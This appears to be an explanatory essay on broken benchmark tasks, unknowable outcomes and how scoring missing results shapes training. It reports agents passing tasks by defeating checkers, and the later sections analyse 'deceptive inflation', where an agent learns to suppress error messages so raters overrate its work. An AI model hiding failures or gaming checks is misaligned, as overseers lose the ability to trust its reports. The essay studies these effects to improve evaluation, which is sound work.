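OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, and then audited that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the 731. In the other, five engineers examined each task and identified 249, or 34.1 percent. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers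 chose as the most common issue for 9.4 percent of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

In October 2026 Dan and colleagues, at the companies Scale AI and Reflection AI, released a revised version after reviewing all 731 tasks. Several rounds of automated audits flagged possible defects, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags from the last round and repairing tasks. To test a corrected instruction, they gave it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and accepted the correction only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. In all, they repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. They counted each of these 480 tasks once, under the defect that its main edit addressed:

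| Defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Instruction gives away details of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Grading software or environment decides the score | 228 | 19 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

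Instructions that left out necessary details were usually easy to fix, often with a short addition such as an exact value or a name. Tasks with loose tests were nearly always removed, since the engineers did not write new tests. Other instructions gave too much away, which shows that an author can't fix omissions simply by writing down everything the tests contain.

The three audits differ in which tasks they reviewed and in what they counted as a defect:

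| Audit | Tasks reviewed | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because o3 often failed them | Material fault in the tests or description | 59.4% of the 138 |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731, flagged by an automated filter | Task judged broken | 27.4% or 34.1% of the 731 |
| Dan and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | All 731 | Any repair specific to the task, or removal | 66% of the 731 |

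The choice of denominator alone can change the reported share of broken tasks. The engineers in OpenAI's second audit judged 87 percent of the tasks they reviewed to be broken, but the published figure of 34.1 percent divides by the whole benchmark, which in effect treats the 445 unflagged tasks as sound. Calculated the same way, the figure for OpenAI's first audit would have been 16.4 percent.

The threshold explains most of the gap between 30 and 66 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues counted a task as repaired if any of its own files had changed, even if the old version had never produced a wrong verdict. More than half of the 480 repaired tasks are in the row for grading software and environment, and many of those repairs only narrowed a script to the relevant tests. That prevented crashes and timeouts, but the old script may have graded many solutions correctly. The miscellaneous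 row includes 15 instructions that the engineers reworded without fixing a defect. Without these two rows, 212 tasks remain, or 29 percent of the benchmark, which is close to OpenAI's estimate. The match is partly luck, since OpenAI had no category for instructions that give too much away, and the two audits may have flagged different tasks.

### Defects outside the wording

The large row for grading software and environment shows that a well-written task can still be graded wrongly. Dong and colleagues found the same with agents that operate computers through the screen. Two AI judges reviewed 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of these runs, including every one on which the AI judges disagreed.

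| What the review found | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent really failed | 122 |
| The agent succeeded but the checker rejected its work | 16 |
| The task or its environment was broken | 7 |
| The published evidence did not settle the matter | 5 |

The benchmarks were wrong about 23 of the 150 runs, or 15.3 percent, with an uncertainty range of about 10 to 22 percent. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts judged wrong varied by reviewer, from 7.7 percent for one AI judge to 20.2 percent for one of the human groups. The sample contained only runs that the benchmarks had marked as failures, so the audit can't measure how often benchmarks pass bad work. The last row of the table lists the unknowable outcomes, which the reviewers kept separate from the broken tasks.

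The causes of wrong verdicts varied by benchmark. All five in WebArena, a set of web tasks, came from its checker, which in one case failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum. All five in AssistantBench, which sends agents to the open web, came from the environment. One agent was looking for a place to eat, but one search engine returned an error and another showed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out. The reviewers found no wrong verdicts in the 24 runs from WorkArena, which checks records in business software. These comparisons are rough because most of the benchmarks had only about two dozen runs.

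In the Harbor-Index audit, Shi and colleagues traced some failures to the software that connects a benchmark to the agents. In all four GAIA2 tasks that reached human review, this software never triggered the simulated events that the checker required, so every run timed out whatever the agent did. Another task, from a coding benchmark, gave different verdicts depending on the calendar year of the run. For another task, the reference answer came from a faulty version of the haversine formula, which gives the distance between two points on a globe, so an agent that corrected the formula failed.

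One benchmark can have several such faults. Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench. A researcher at Anthropic then found ambiguous tasks, tasks with random results that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Fixing these problems and loosening the restrictions on how the agent could work raised the score to 95 percent, though an unknown share of the gain came from the looser restrictions.

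Some faults that auditors attribute to the environment are really unknowable outcomes. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, a test needed a program that was missing from the machine, so the machine skipped the test and the grading software recorded a failure. Dan and colleagues counted this as a defect in the task and removed the task. But the rule for passing was sound. The failure was recorded without checking whether the code worked, which could have been done by running the test on a machine that had the program.

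## How to tell which of the two has happened

A test that needed a missing program and a policy that didn't cover gifts require different repairs, and two tests can tell such cases apart. By the *record test*, the outcome was unknown if a complete and truthful record of the run would settle the verdict but the grader didn't have that record. By the *reader test*, the specification is broken if competent readers with the complete record would still disagree about the verdict, or would agree that the written verdict is wrong.

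In the unlogged check, the lost steps would show whether the agent checked eligibility before it paid out the 60. Anyone who read those steps alongside the policy would reach the same verdict, so the outcome was unknown and the policy is sound. With the unforeseen customer, the grader already has the whole record. The policy is broken because five support managers who read that record might still disagree. Some might approve the refund because the item was recent and unused, and others might refuse it because the policy refers only to buyers.

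Readers can also agree with one another but disagree with the specification. Suppose a customer paid in yen and the agent refunded 4,000 yen, about 25 dollars. The policy caps refunds at 100 without specifying a currency, so a program that compares the two numbers would fail the agent, and all five managers would call that verdict a mistake.

The reader test only works if readers have a complete record. Readers who have part of it may disagree because they guess differently about the rest, and that disagreement isn't evidence about the policy. If the log is lost, a grader can still apply the tests by writing out the possible records, one in which the agent ran the check and one in which it didn't, and asking readers for a verdict on each. If the readers agree with one another on each record, the grader only needs to know which record is true.

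### Shortcuts and what they miss

Convening five experts for every task is expensive, so auditors use cheaper methods. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI model imagine the experts. The model imagines giving five competent developers in the field the instruction without the tests. If most of them would write solutions that the tests reject, the task is defective. Under this rule, a clear but very hard task is not defective, and neither is a vague task whose expected approach is standard in the field. A gap in the instruction is minor if a developer could fill it with some work, such as searching the project's history, and major if no amount of expertise would help.

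No developers take part, so the result depends on how accurately the model predicts what they would do. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently fixed 21 problems that could mislead an agent. The auditor found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. When people checked 56 of the major defects the auditor had reported on various benchmarks, they fully confirmed 73 percent and at least partly confirmed 91 percent.

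The five-developer rule also misses tests that let bad solutions pass, because it only concerns good solutions that fail. All five developers would pass the SWE-Bench Pro task that required a cache, but so would a solution whose cache never stored anything. Wang and colleagues count overly loose tests as defects, but the auditor has to read the tests to find them.

Records of runs also help identify faulty specifications. Wang and colleagues compared audits that used only the task's files with ones that also used recorded attempts. The auditor rated only about half as major from the files alone, out of the defects it rated as major when it also had the attempts. Some defects, such as an environment that has changed since the author wrote the task, show up only when the task is run.

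OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro used five real engineers per task, but they saw the tests and the reference solution from the start. They could judge whether a test was fair, but they couldn't show what they would have written without seeing either. Dan and colleagues came closer to the imagined experiment by testing corrected instructions on an engineer new to the task, though they used only one.

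Another shortcut is a *reference solution*, a known working output that passes all the graders. Anthropic recommends having one for every task. It proves that the task can be passed, but not that a pass is deserved or that other good solutions would pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 tasks from that benchmark, describes one taken from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. Flipt's developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark copied the tests from before they fixed it. One test checks whether 3 "is not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4. The correct answer is "true", but the test expects "false", so the original faulty code passes and a correct solution fails. Giving the task to five developers would have exposed the problem immediately.

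A pass rate of zero over many attempts is the easiest warning sign to check. This check misses underspecified tasks that a model passes because it saw the missing details in training, as GPT-5.2 did with the `edit_only` parameter. A zero can also mean that the task is hard, and a study of Terminal-Bench shows how much work it takes to tell the difference.

### 125 tasks that no agent passed

*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines the construction records of Terminal-Bench 3, the next version of the benchmark. Contributors submitted 1,081 proposals, many of them for new tasks, and the records covered 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs, at a logged cost of $105,933. Of those runs, 21,219 were ordinary attempts by agents. Another 1,605 tested the task author's reference solution against the checker, and 1,309 tested an empty solution, which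 the checker should reject. In the remaining 4,668, the agent was instructed to pass by any available route.

No ordinary attempt had passed 125 of the tasks. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues took each of these through a fixed series of conditions and labeled it by the first one that applied:

| Condition, in order | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The author's reference solution failed the checker | 14 |
| Infrastructure caused at least half of the agents' failures | 8 |
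| Firm evidence showed that an agent could pass by defeating the checker | 4 |
| The reference solution had run at least once and passed every time | 78 |
| None of the above | 21 |

Only the 78 are candidates for real difficulty. For the other 47, the zero isn't good evidence about what agents can do.

The 14 tasks with broken answer checks have a reference solution and a checker that contradict each other, so at least one of the two needs repair. The 4 tasks have a checker that accepts work it should reject. A task counted among these 4 only if a lasting change that defeated the check was found independently of the score. Gaining access to the checker's files didn't count, nor did tampering that the agent later undid, so more than 4 of the tasks may be open to exploits.

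The 8 tasks with infrastructure failures are closer to unknowable outcomes. In one, all 18 attempts crashed before the agent did any substantial work. The rule for passing may be good, but nobody has seen an agent try the task on a working machine. A better log of the crashed runs wouldn't help, because the agent did too little in them to judge.

For the last 21 tasks, it is unknown whether the specification is broken. A successful reference run would have put a task among the 78, and a failed one would have put it among the 14. The study's counts imply that none of the 21 has a recorded reference pass, so there is apparently no usable record of the task author's solution being run through the checker. This is the record test applied to the task instead of the run. In most cases, someone could find out whether the task can be passed by running the reference solution. Until then, between 78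 and 99 tasks are candidates for real difficulty. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues warn against treating an undetermined task as halfway between hard and broken, since it is one or the other and the evidence doesn't show which.

Even the 78 are only candidates. The reference solution had run just once in 53 of them. A single run doesn't show that the checker gives the same answer every time or that it would accept a different valid solution. It also doesn't show that agents failed at the part the author meant to be hard, because some agents spend most of their effort installing software. The labels also involved judgment. A panel of AI judges was unanimous on 48 of 53 disputed runs, but its majority matched labels assigned by hand on only 41.

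Of the 125 tasks, 26 (about one in five) had a demonstrated fault in the checking or the infrastructure. That share seems low given Anthropic's view that a zero usually means a broken task, but Anthropic was describing a zero over something like 100 attempts, and tasks across the whole benchmark averaged about 33 ordinary attempts. Contributors were also trying to write tasks that leading models would fail, so a larger share of zeros should be genuine. One in five is still enough to justify checking every zero.

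Faulty tasks often have pass rates well above zero. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also looked at 555 task proposals closed without being accepted. Agents passed tasks rejected as ambiguous or underspecified 17 percent of the time on average, and tasks rejected for an exploitable checker 41 percent of the time. These figures are rough because a single AI judge assigned the reasons for rejection, but checking only tasks with a pass rate of zero would clearly miss many defects.

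To explain the remaining zeros, the study proposes giving agents increasingly large hints while holding everything else fixed, but it did not run this experiment. If a small hint turns failure into success, the task may have lacked a necessary detail. The ".app" suffix in SWE-Bench Pro was one such missing detail. But a hint can also give away the hard part, so someone still has to judge whether a competent developer could have worked it out from the instruction.

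### What disagreement reveals

Rules of behavior rarely have a reference solution, so developers depend more on whether readers agree. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) studied a task where people decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They examined 450 pairs of sentences with 100 judgments each, and 60 more on which five annotators had reached no majority. They found ten sources of disagreement and grouped them into uncertainty in what the sentences mean, gaps in the guidelines, and annotators' habits.

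One pair consisted of two questions, "Where is art?" and "What is the place of virtue?" The guidelines had a specification gap because they didn't define when one question contradicts another, and 59 people chose "neither" while 40 chose "contradicts". Annotators can also agree because they share a habit. They tend to overlook small additions, and 97 of 100 accepted that a statement about empty hospital beds implied the same statement with "said the report" added, although the original mentioned no report.

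Jiang and de Marneffe also distinguish uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about how to read a sentence, which is close to the difference between an unknowable outcome and a broken specification. In one pair of sentences, someone calls a thing absurd and Sir James nods. Asked whether Sir James thinks it is absurd, 63 people said yes and 35 said the text didn't settle it. The sentences are clear, but nobody knows what Sir James thinks. In another pair, about who could restrict the timing of a product release, the answer depended on whether the second sentence referred to the time before or after the release was issued. Both readings were possible, but 90 people gave the same answer.

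The split vote came from a missing fact, while nearly everyone agreed on the pair with an ambiguous sentence, so counting votes can't show which problem a grader has. In eight of the ten categories, at least 80 of 100 people chose the same answer on between an eighth and a quarter of the pairs, even though those pairs had an identifiable source of disagreement. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest asking annotators to explain their choices or letting them choose more than one answer, but leave this to later work.

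*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a later taxonomy, points out that ambiguous text can divide people systematically by background, so a panel of similar readers may agree on something that a more varied panel would dispute.

Some disagreements are about taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why human raters disagree about which of two chatbot answers is better. Underspecified requests contributed to 20 percent of the disagreements in one dataset and 22 percent in another, and errors in the answers contributed to 14 and 24 percent. The most common cause was length, at 38 and 44 percent. No further fact would settle whether advice on buying a necklace should take 53 words or 356. Either the instructions to raters have to state a preference, or the developer has to accept that both answers are good.

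*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to find faulty rules through disagreement. It tests the documents, often called model specs or constitutions, in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had AI models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

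Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. The researchers scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it). They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values divided the models more. More than 70,000 of the roughly 300,000 scenarios substantially divided most of the models.

They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, the only detailed document of its kind that was public at the time. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the spec, the request and the answer, and decided by majority vote whether there was a problem. All five models gave problematic answers to the same scenario in 1.1 percent of a random sample, and in 5.1 percent of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another. They reasoned that five different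 answers ought to include at least one that complies, so if none does, the fault may lie with the spec.

Some of these cases involved contradictory rules. When a user asked for risky information that had a plausible research use, answering broke the safety rules, but refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions. Other cases involved vague terms. Two answers took opposite sides on charging different prices in rich and poor regions, and the graders faulted both for lacking an "objective point of view", although it is unclear what an objective view of that question would be.

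A shared failure doesn't prove that the spec is at fault, because models from one company may have learned the same bad habit. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which conflicted with the spec's provision on presenting any point of view. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues see a tension between that provision and the spec's demand for factual accuracy, but the models may just have been too cautious. The study confirms its diagnosis with examples but doesn't count how many flagged scenarios contained a real defect, so the 5.1 percent measures only how often scenarios were flagged.

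The graders' disagreements are better evidence about the wording, since all three had the full text of every answer. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1 percent, o3 in 35.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5 percent. Their agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 approved because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude objected that leaving out established science was inaccurate. Strictness alone doesn't explain the disagreements, since Claude also approved a simplified example of how banks assess loans that o3 rejected for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the spec rather than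 oversights.

### Hard cases

The two tests give less obvious answers when a rule concerns intentions. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five open models judge real conversations against 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. One rule was that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and at least one judge dissented in more than 85 percent of the scenarios. Taken literally, this rule is about what the response indicates, and the judges could see the whole response, so the wording probably caused the disagreement. Telling the judges how to interpret a rule, such as narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose, generally made them more consistent, but only a few of the twelve strategies helped with this rule.

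Suppose the rule required the model to actually have the desire. Readers who knew the model's motive might all agree on the verdict, so this is by definition an unknowable outcome. But no log contains the motive, so the practical fix is to rewrite the specification in terms of conduct a grader can observe.

A rule about the burden of proof can turn a missing fact into a clear verdict. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a betting market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to comment, so the market resolved as "no". Everything relevant to the contract was known, since everyone could see that there was no confirmation. Whether the contract was broken depends on its purpose. It gave the wrong answer about the missile,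 and Gil classes it as misaligned with what the people asking wanted to know. He doesn't think requiring confirmation was obviously wrong, though, because such confirmations normally accompany launches.

The refund policy could have a similar rule that a refund fails unless an eligibility check was logged. A refund with an unlogged check would then fail, and graders wouldn't need to recover any evidence to decide that. The company may want this if the agent is responsible for keeping the log. But if the logging software lost the entry, readers would probably agree that the agent doesn't deserve to fail, and the rule would count as broken for this case under the reader test.

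A single run can also have both problems. Suppose the log has lost the eligibility check and the customer received the item as a gift. The verdict then depends on a fact and on a decision about the policy:

| | Policy allows refunds for gifts | Policy doesn't allow them |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ran the check | Pass | Fail |
| Agent skipped the check | Fail | Fail |

The run fails if the recovered log shows that the agent skipped the check or if the company decides against refunding gifts, so either answer might be enough on its own, but a pass requires both. It makes sense to start with whichever answer is easier to get, but the grader should record both problems, because the gift question will come up again even if the log is enough to grade this run. The Terminal-Bench labels don't record multiple problems, since each task has only the first label that applied. The engineers in OpenAI's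 audit could choose several labels for a task, and did so more often than the AI agents that reviewed the same tasks.

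## What training learns from outcomes nobody could check

When a developer knows that a run's outcome is unknowable, the training software must still count the run as a failure, count it as a pass, give it a fixed partial score or leave it out. The reason the outcome is unknown determines which of these options teaches the model the wrong thing.

Suppose the refund agent can work in three styles. In style A, it succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the grader can always check the result. In style B, it succeeds 50 percent of the time, visibly fails 20 percent of the time, and fails the other 30 percent of the time without leaving any evidence the grader can see. Style C would succeed 80 percent of the time, but it depends on a test server that crashes at random and erases the results of 30 percent of its runs. The server that real customers use doesn't crash, so C is the best style and B is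 the worst.

| Treatment of the unknown runs | A | B | C | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True success rate) | 60% | 50% | 80% | C, A, B |
| Scored as failures | 60% | 50% | 56% | A, C, B |
| Scored as passes | 60% | 80% | 86% | C, B, A |
| Scored at 60% | 60% | 68% | 74% | C, B, A |
| Left out | 60% | 71% | 80% | C, B, A |

The first of the four treatments puts A above B, but it also puts A above C because it includes the crashes in C's average. The other three make B look better than A. Leaving the runs out gives exactly the right figure for C but the wrong one for B, because all the runs missing from B are failures.

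Some fixed marks would rank the three styles correctly. A mark of 0.2, for example, gives averages of 60, 56 and 62 percent. But only marks between about 0.14 and 0.33 work here, and nobody could find that range without already knowing the true success rates. The visible results aren't enough, because B and C look alike. In 100 runs, the grader sees 50 passes, 20 failures and 30 blanks from B, and 56 passes, 14 failures and 30 blanks from C.

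The problem is worse than the table shows, because a model in training can change how often its results go missing. If every unknown run scores 0.6, the agent gains 0.6 each time it hides a failure. Leaving a run out has nearly the same effect as giving it the average score of its group, so hiding a failure also raises the agent's score under that rule. An agent that succeeds once in 100 runs and hides its 99 failures averages 100 percent if the developer passes unknown runs or leaves them out, and 60.4 percent if they score 0.6. It averages 1 percent if unknown runs count as failures, which is the only one of these rules under which hiding a failure gains nothing.

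### Why the result is missing

When results are missing, statisticians ask whether the reason is connected to the results themselves. The crashes in style C affect good and bad runs alike, so the surviving runs are a fair sample. In style B, a result is missing only if the run failed, so the surviving runs are biased, and collecting more of them won't remove the bias.

The standard terms are *missing at random* for C and *missing not at random* for B. The first is a little misleading, because C loses results far more often than A does. It still applies as long as the difference depends on something the developer can see, such as the style, and not on the result. Leaving out C's erased runs gives the agent 30 percent fewer runs to learn from, but it doesn't teach the agent anything false about C.

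Developers need information from outside the scores to find out which kind of gap they have. If they thoroughly investigated 20 of B's blank runs, they would find no successes. If they repeated 20 of C's erased runs on a working server, they would expect about 16 successes. These checks also show that the right mark for an unknown run is 0 for B and 0.8 for C, so no single mark suits both.

A gap like B's gives the model something to learn, unlike random grading errors, which don't depend on anything the model did beyond whether it was right. The model can get fewer bad marks by failing less or by failing where nobody can check, and the scores alone don't favor failing less.

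### Raters who score what they believe happened

A human rater who must score a run without seeing the result has to guess. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when developers train on such guesses using reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, raters compare pairs of runs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the agent trains on the reward model's scores.

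In their model, the rater sees only part of each run and forms a belief about what happened. The rater tends to choose the run that seems more valuable, and does so more reliably when the difference seems large. The training software treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. The reward model therefore learns how valuable raters believe a run is, and the agent learns to raise that believed value.

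Their main example is an agent that installs graphics-card software while the rater reads only the log. After installing the first package, the agent can stop, install a second one normally, or install it with an added command that discards error messages. A successful install appears in the log with or without that command. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the agent either never tried to install it or failed and hid the error.

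In an invented example of how the agent learns to hide errors, a successful install is worth 10, no attempt is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −5. A failure with a hidden error is worth −7, because the user will have trouble finding the cause. If the install works half the time, normal logging is worth 2.5 on average and hiding errors is worth 1.5, so the agent should log normally.

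If the rater thinks there is an even chance that a silent log means a hidden failure, the rater values a silent log at −3.5, which is better than the −5 for a visible error message. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 3.25 and normal logging still 2.5, so the agent learns to hide errors. It learns to show them only if the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in seven, or about 71 percent. At 80 percent, for example, the rater values a silent log at −5.6. In simulations with their own values, Lang and colleagues found that the agent's behavior switched exactly where the theory predicted.

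They call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent's behavior looks better to the rater than the truly best behavior would, and the rater overrates it by more. The definition concerns the effect on the rater and doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

The opposite error also does harm. In a second example, the log records only errors by default, so a successful install leaves no entry. A rater who takes the missing entry to mean that the agent never tried will underrate good work. The agent then learns to produce a long, detailed log that the user doesn't want. This is *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up real value to make its success visible. The refund agent might do the same by listing every lookup in its closing message to a customer who only wanted the money.

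Making raters generally more trusting or more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. When the simulated rater was 90 percent sure that a silent log meant a successful install, the agent skipped the install and still got credit for it. In another test, the install worked only one time in ten, so the agent should not have tried it. But the rater was 90 percent sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure. The agent attempted the install with normal logging because doing nothing would have looked worse to the rater than a logged failure.

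The main theorem generalizes these examples. Call the average value that the rater believes a behavior has its apparent value. It differs from the true value only through the rater's mistakes:

apparent value = true value + average overrating − average underrating

Suppose no behavior is both truly best and best in the rater's eyes. The behavior that looks best then has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best one. According to the equation, this can happen only if the rater overrates it more than the truly best behavior, underrates it less, or both. More overrating with a higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and less underrating with a lower true value is overjustification. If training finds the behavior that looks best, the agent must therefore show at least one of the two.

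The theorem assumes that raters always see the same thing when the same events occur, that there are unlimited comparisons, and that raters choose according to the value they believe each option has, with a regular kind of noise. Real raters are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. Lang and colleagues also leave out agents that report on their own work, as the refund agent does in its closing message. Such reports give an agent a more direct way to mislead.

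Another assumption is that the rater doesn't know exactly how often the agent behaves in each way. A perfect reasoner who did know would give scores that are right on average, even without seeing anything. Such a rater would give B's blank runs 0 and C's blank runs 0.8. But every training update changes how the agent behaves, so the rater's knowledge goes out of date.

One remedy is to give the training software a description of what the rater could see and probably believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary training had missed the best behavior. The method found the best behavior in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck, and failed in the fourth, a version of the hidden-error example. A successful install looks the same to raters whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so nobody can infer from raters' choices how much each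 kind of success is worth. A reward model could assign an enormous value to success with errors discarded and still predict every choice correctly. More comparisons based on the same view would not correct it. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap ratings based on a partial view with some expensive ones based on the full run.

They also cite two experimental papers from 2024 in which models learned to deceive raters who had a limited view or limited time. Later work has found related effects in training where software rather than a rater assigns the scores.

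### Truncated runs

Results in training are probably missing most often because a run was truncated, meaning a length or time limit stopped it before it finished. If finishing within the limit is part of the task, the run failed. But often the limit exists only to save computing time. In that case, a run that was one step from the right answer and a run that was repeating the same steps both end without an answer, and the grader can't tell what either would have produced.

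These results are not missing at random, because hard problems and attempts that have gone wrong take longer and so are more likely to be truncated. In the earlier example, truncation would usually fall somewhere between the crashes of style C and the hidden failures of style B.

By default, many systems score truncated runs as failures. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, objects that this penalizes sound reasoning merely for being long and may confuse the model about whether its reasoning was valid. Its developers started from GRPO, the method that compares each run with its group's average, and left truncated runs out of the update. Training became markedly more stable. They then added further changes one at a time, and measured the result on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students:

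| Change added | Score |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 30 |
| Leave truncated runs out | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalize length gradually near the limit | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Replace tasks that every run passed or every run failed | 50 |

Exclusion added six points, more than any other change except the last. Because the changes came in a fixed order, the table doesn't show how much exclusion would add to the finished system.

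The fourth row brought back a penalty for length. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. Between 16,384 tokens and the limit of 20,480, the penalty rises evenly from 0 to 1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5. Unlike a flat failing score for truncated runs, this penalty pushes the model toward shorter answers before it reaches the limit, and it distinguishes a correct answer that is slightly too long from a wrong one.

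"Leaving a run out" can mean two things, and the choice between them can determine what the model learns. The developer can skip the update for the run's own tokens but still count its score in the group's average, or can also remove the score from the average. In the earlier example of four runs at one task, removing the unsettled run's zero from the average gave the passed runs a smaller advantage and the failed run a larger penalty.

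### What exclusion optimizes

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) examined this choice in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO derives. PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict a run's score, whereas GRPO averages the scores of a group. The advantage in PPO is the actual score minus the prediction. A developer can leave truncated runs out of the model's updates, the critic's training, or both.

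Leaving them out of both changes the goal of training. For a single task, let P be the probability that a run finishes. Let S be the sum, over all runs that could finish, of each run's probability times its score. The average score among finished runs is then S ÷ P.

1. A critic that trains only on finished runs learns to predict their average score, so its prediction is V = S ÷ P.
2. The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which to change the model to raise it fastest. By the quotient rule, the gradient of S ÷ P is (gradient of S − V × gradient of P) ÷ P.
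3. Both S and P are sums over finished runs. The part in parentheses is therefore the sum, over those runs, of (score − V) × the gradient of the run's probability.
4. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Dividing by P then turns the sum into an average over finished runs:

gradient of S ÷ P = average over finished runs of (score − V) × gradient of log probability

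The right-hand side is exactly the update that the model gets when truncated runs are missing from both places. Training therefore raises the average score of the runs that finish, regardless of what share finish. A model can raise this average by answering better or by finishing only the attempts that go well.

The derivation assumes a perfectly accurate critic, treats a whole answer as one action, and ignores PPO's limits on the size of an update. The match isn't exact in practice, because the critic makes a prediction at every token. The predicted failure still occurred when Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on 200 coding problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they excluded truncated runs from both networks' training, the average score among finished runs rose, but the share of truncated runs approached 100 percent and the average over all runs stayed low.

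The same rule also led to more truncation and falling scores on mathematics problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Keeping every truncated run wasn't a reliable alternative, because scores on the coding problems then collapsed repeatedly.

Zhou and colleagues prefer to leave truncated runs out of the model's updates but keep them in the critic's training. The critic then predicts the average over all runs. If finished runs score better than that, the update gets an extra push toward finishing. But this only partly removes the bias, as the refund agent can show. Suppose it uses styles A and B equally often, and B's hidden failures have a recorded score of 0. The table gives the average advantage per run in each style, with an omitted run contributing nothing:

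| B's hidden runs | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in both, scored 0 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Left out of the model's updates only | +0.05 | +0.12 |
| Left out of both | −0.05 | +0.05 |

If training leaves the hidden runs out of both, it discourages the better style, A, and encourages the worse one, B. If it leaves them out of only the model's updates, it encourages both styles, but B more than A, so B still becomes more common. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains, but show that it is at most a constant times the share of truncated runs, so it matters little when few runs reach the limit.

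Their experiments also show that the exclusion rule alone doesn't decide whether training is stable. On the coding problems, excluding truncated runs only from the model's updates worked best of the three rules, but two of three runs collapsed when they repeated it with different starting points for the critic. On mathematics, it performed much like the run without exclusion for a while, then collapsed too. Its best score there was 60.7, compared with 64.1 for ordinary PPO. The complete EasyPPO method uses the same exclusion rule and adds two changes that make the critic less sensitive to noisy scores, and none of its runs collapsed.

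### Longer answers and forced answers

Answers may get longer if truncated runs carry no penalty. *VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports this from applying the DAPO recipe to a three-billion-parameter model on CountDown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Leaving out truncated runs produced the longest answers of any setup and didn't improve accuracy. The gradual length penalty produced the shortest answers, but the model explored less, which held it back. The paper cites two others from 2025 with similar findings.

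This conflicts with DAPO's six-point gain, but the settings were very different. DAPO trained a model ten times as large on competition mathematics and allowed answers of up to 20,480 tokens. He, Luo and colleagues mostly set the limit at 3,072 tokens in their main CountDown tests and report that the models often exceeded it. If the bias from exclusion grows with the share of truncated runs, as the EasyPPO analysis suggests, exclusion should work less well in the CountDown tests. Neither paper tested this explanation. He, Luo and colleagues got the best results by keeping all runs, leaving the scores unchanged and giving long answers less weight in each update. In the DAPO recipe, this reached 91.3 percent accuracy.

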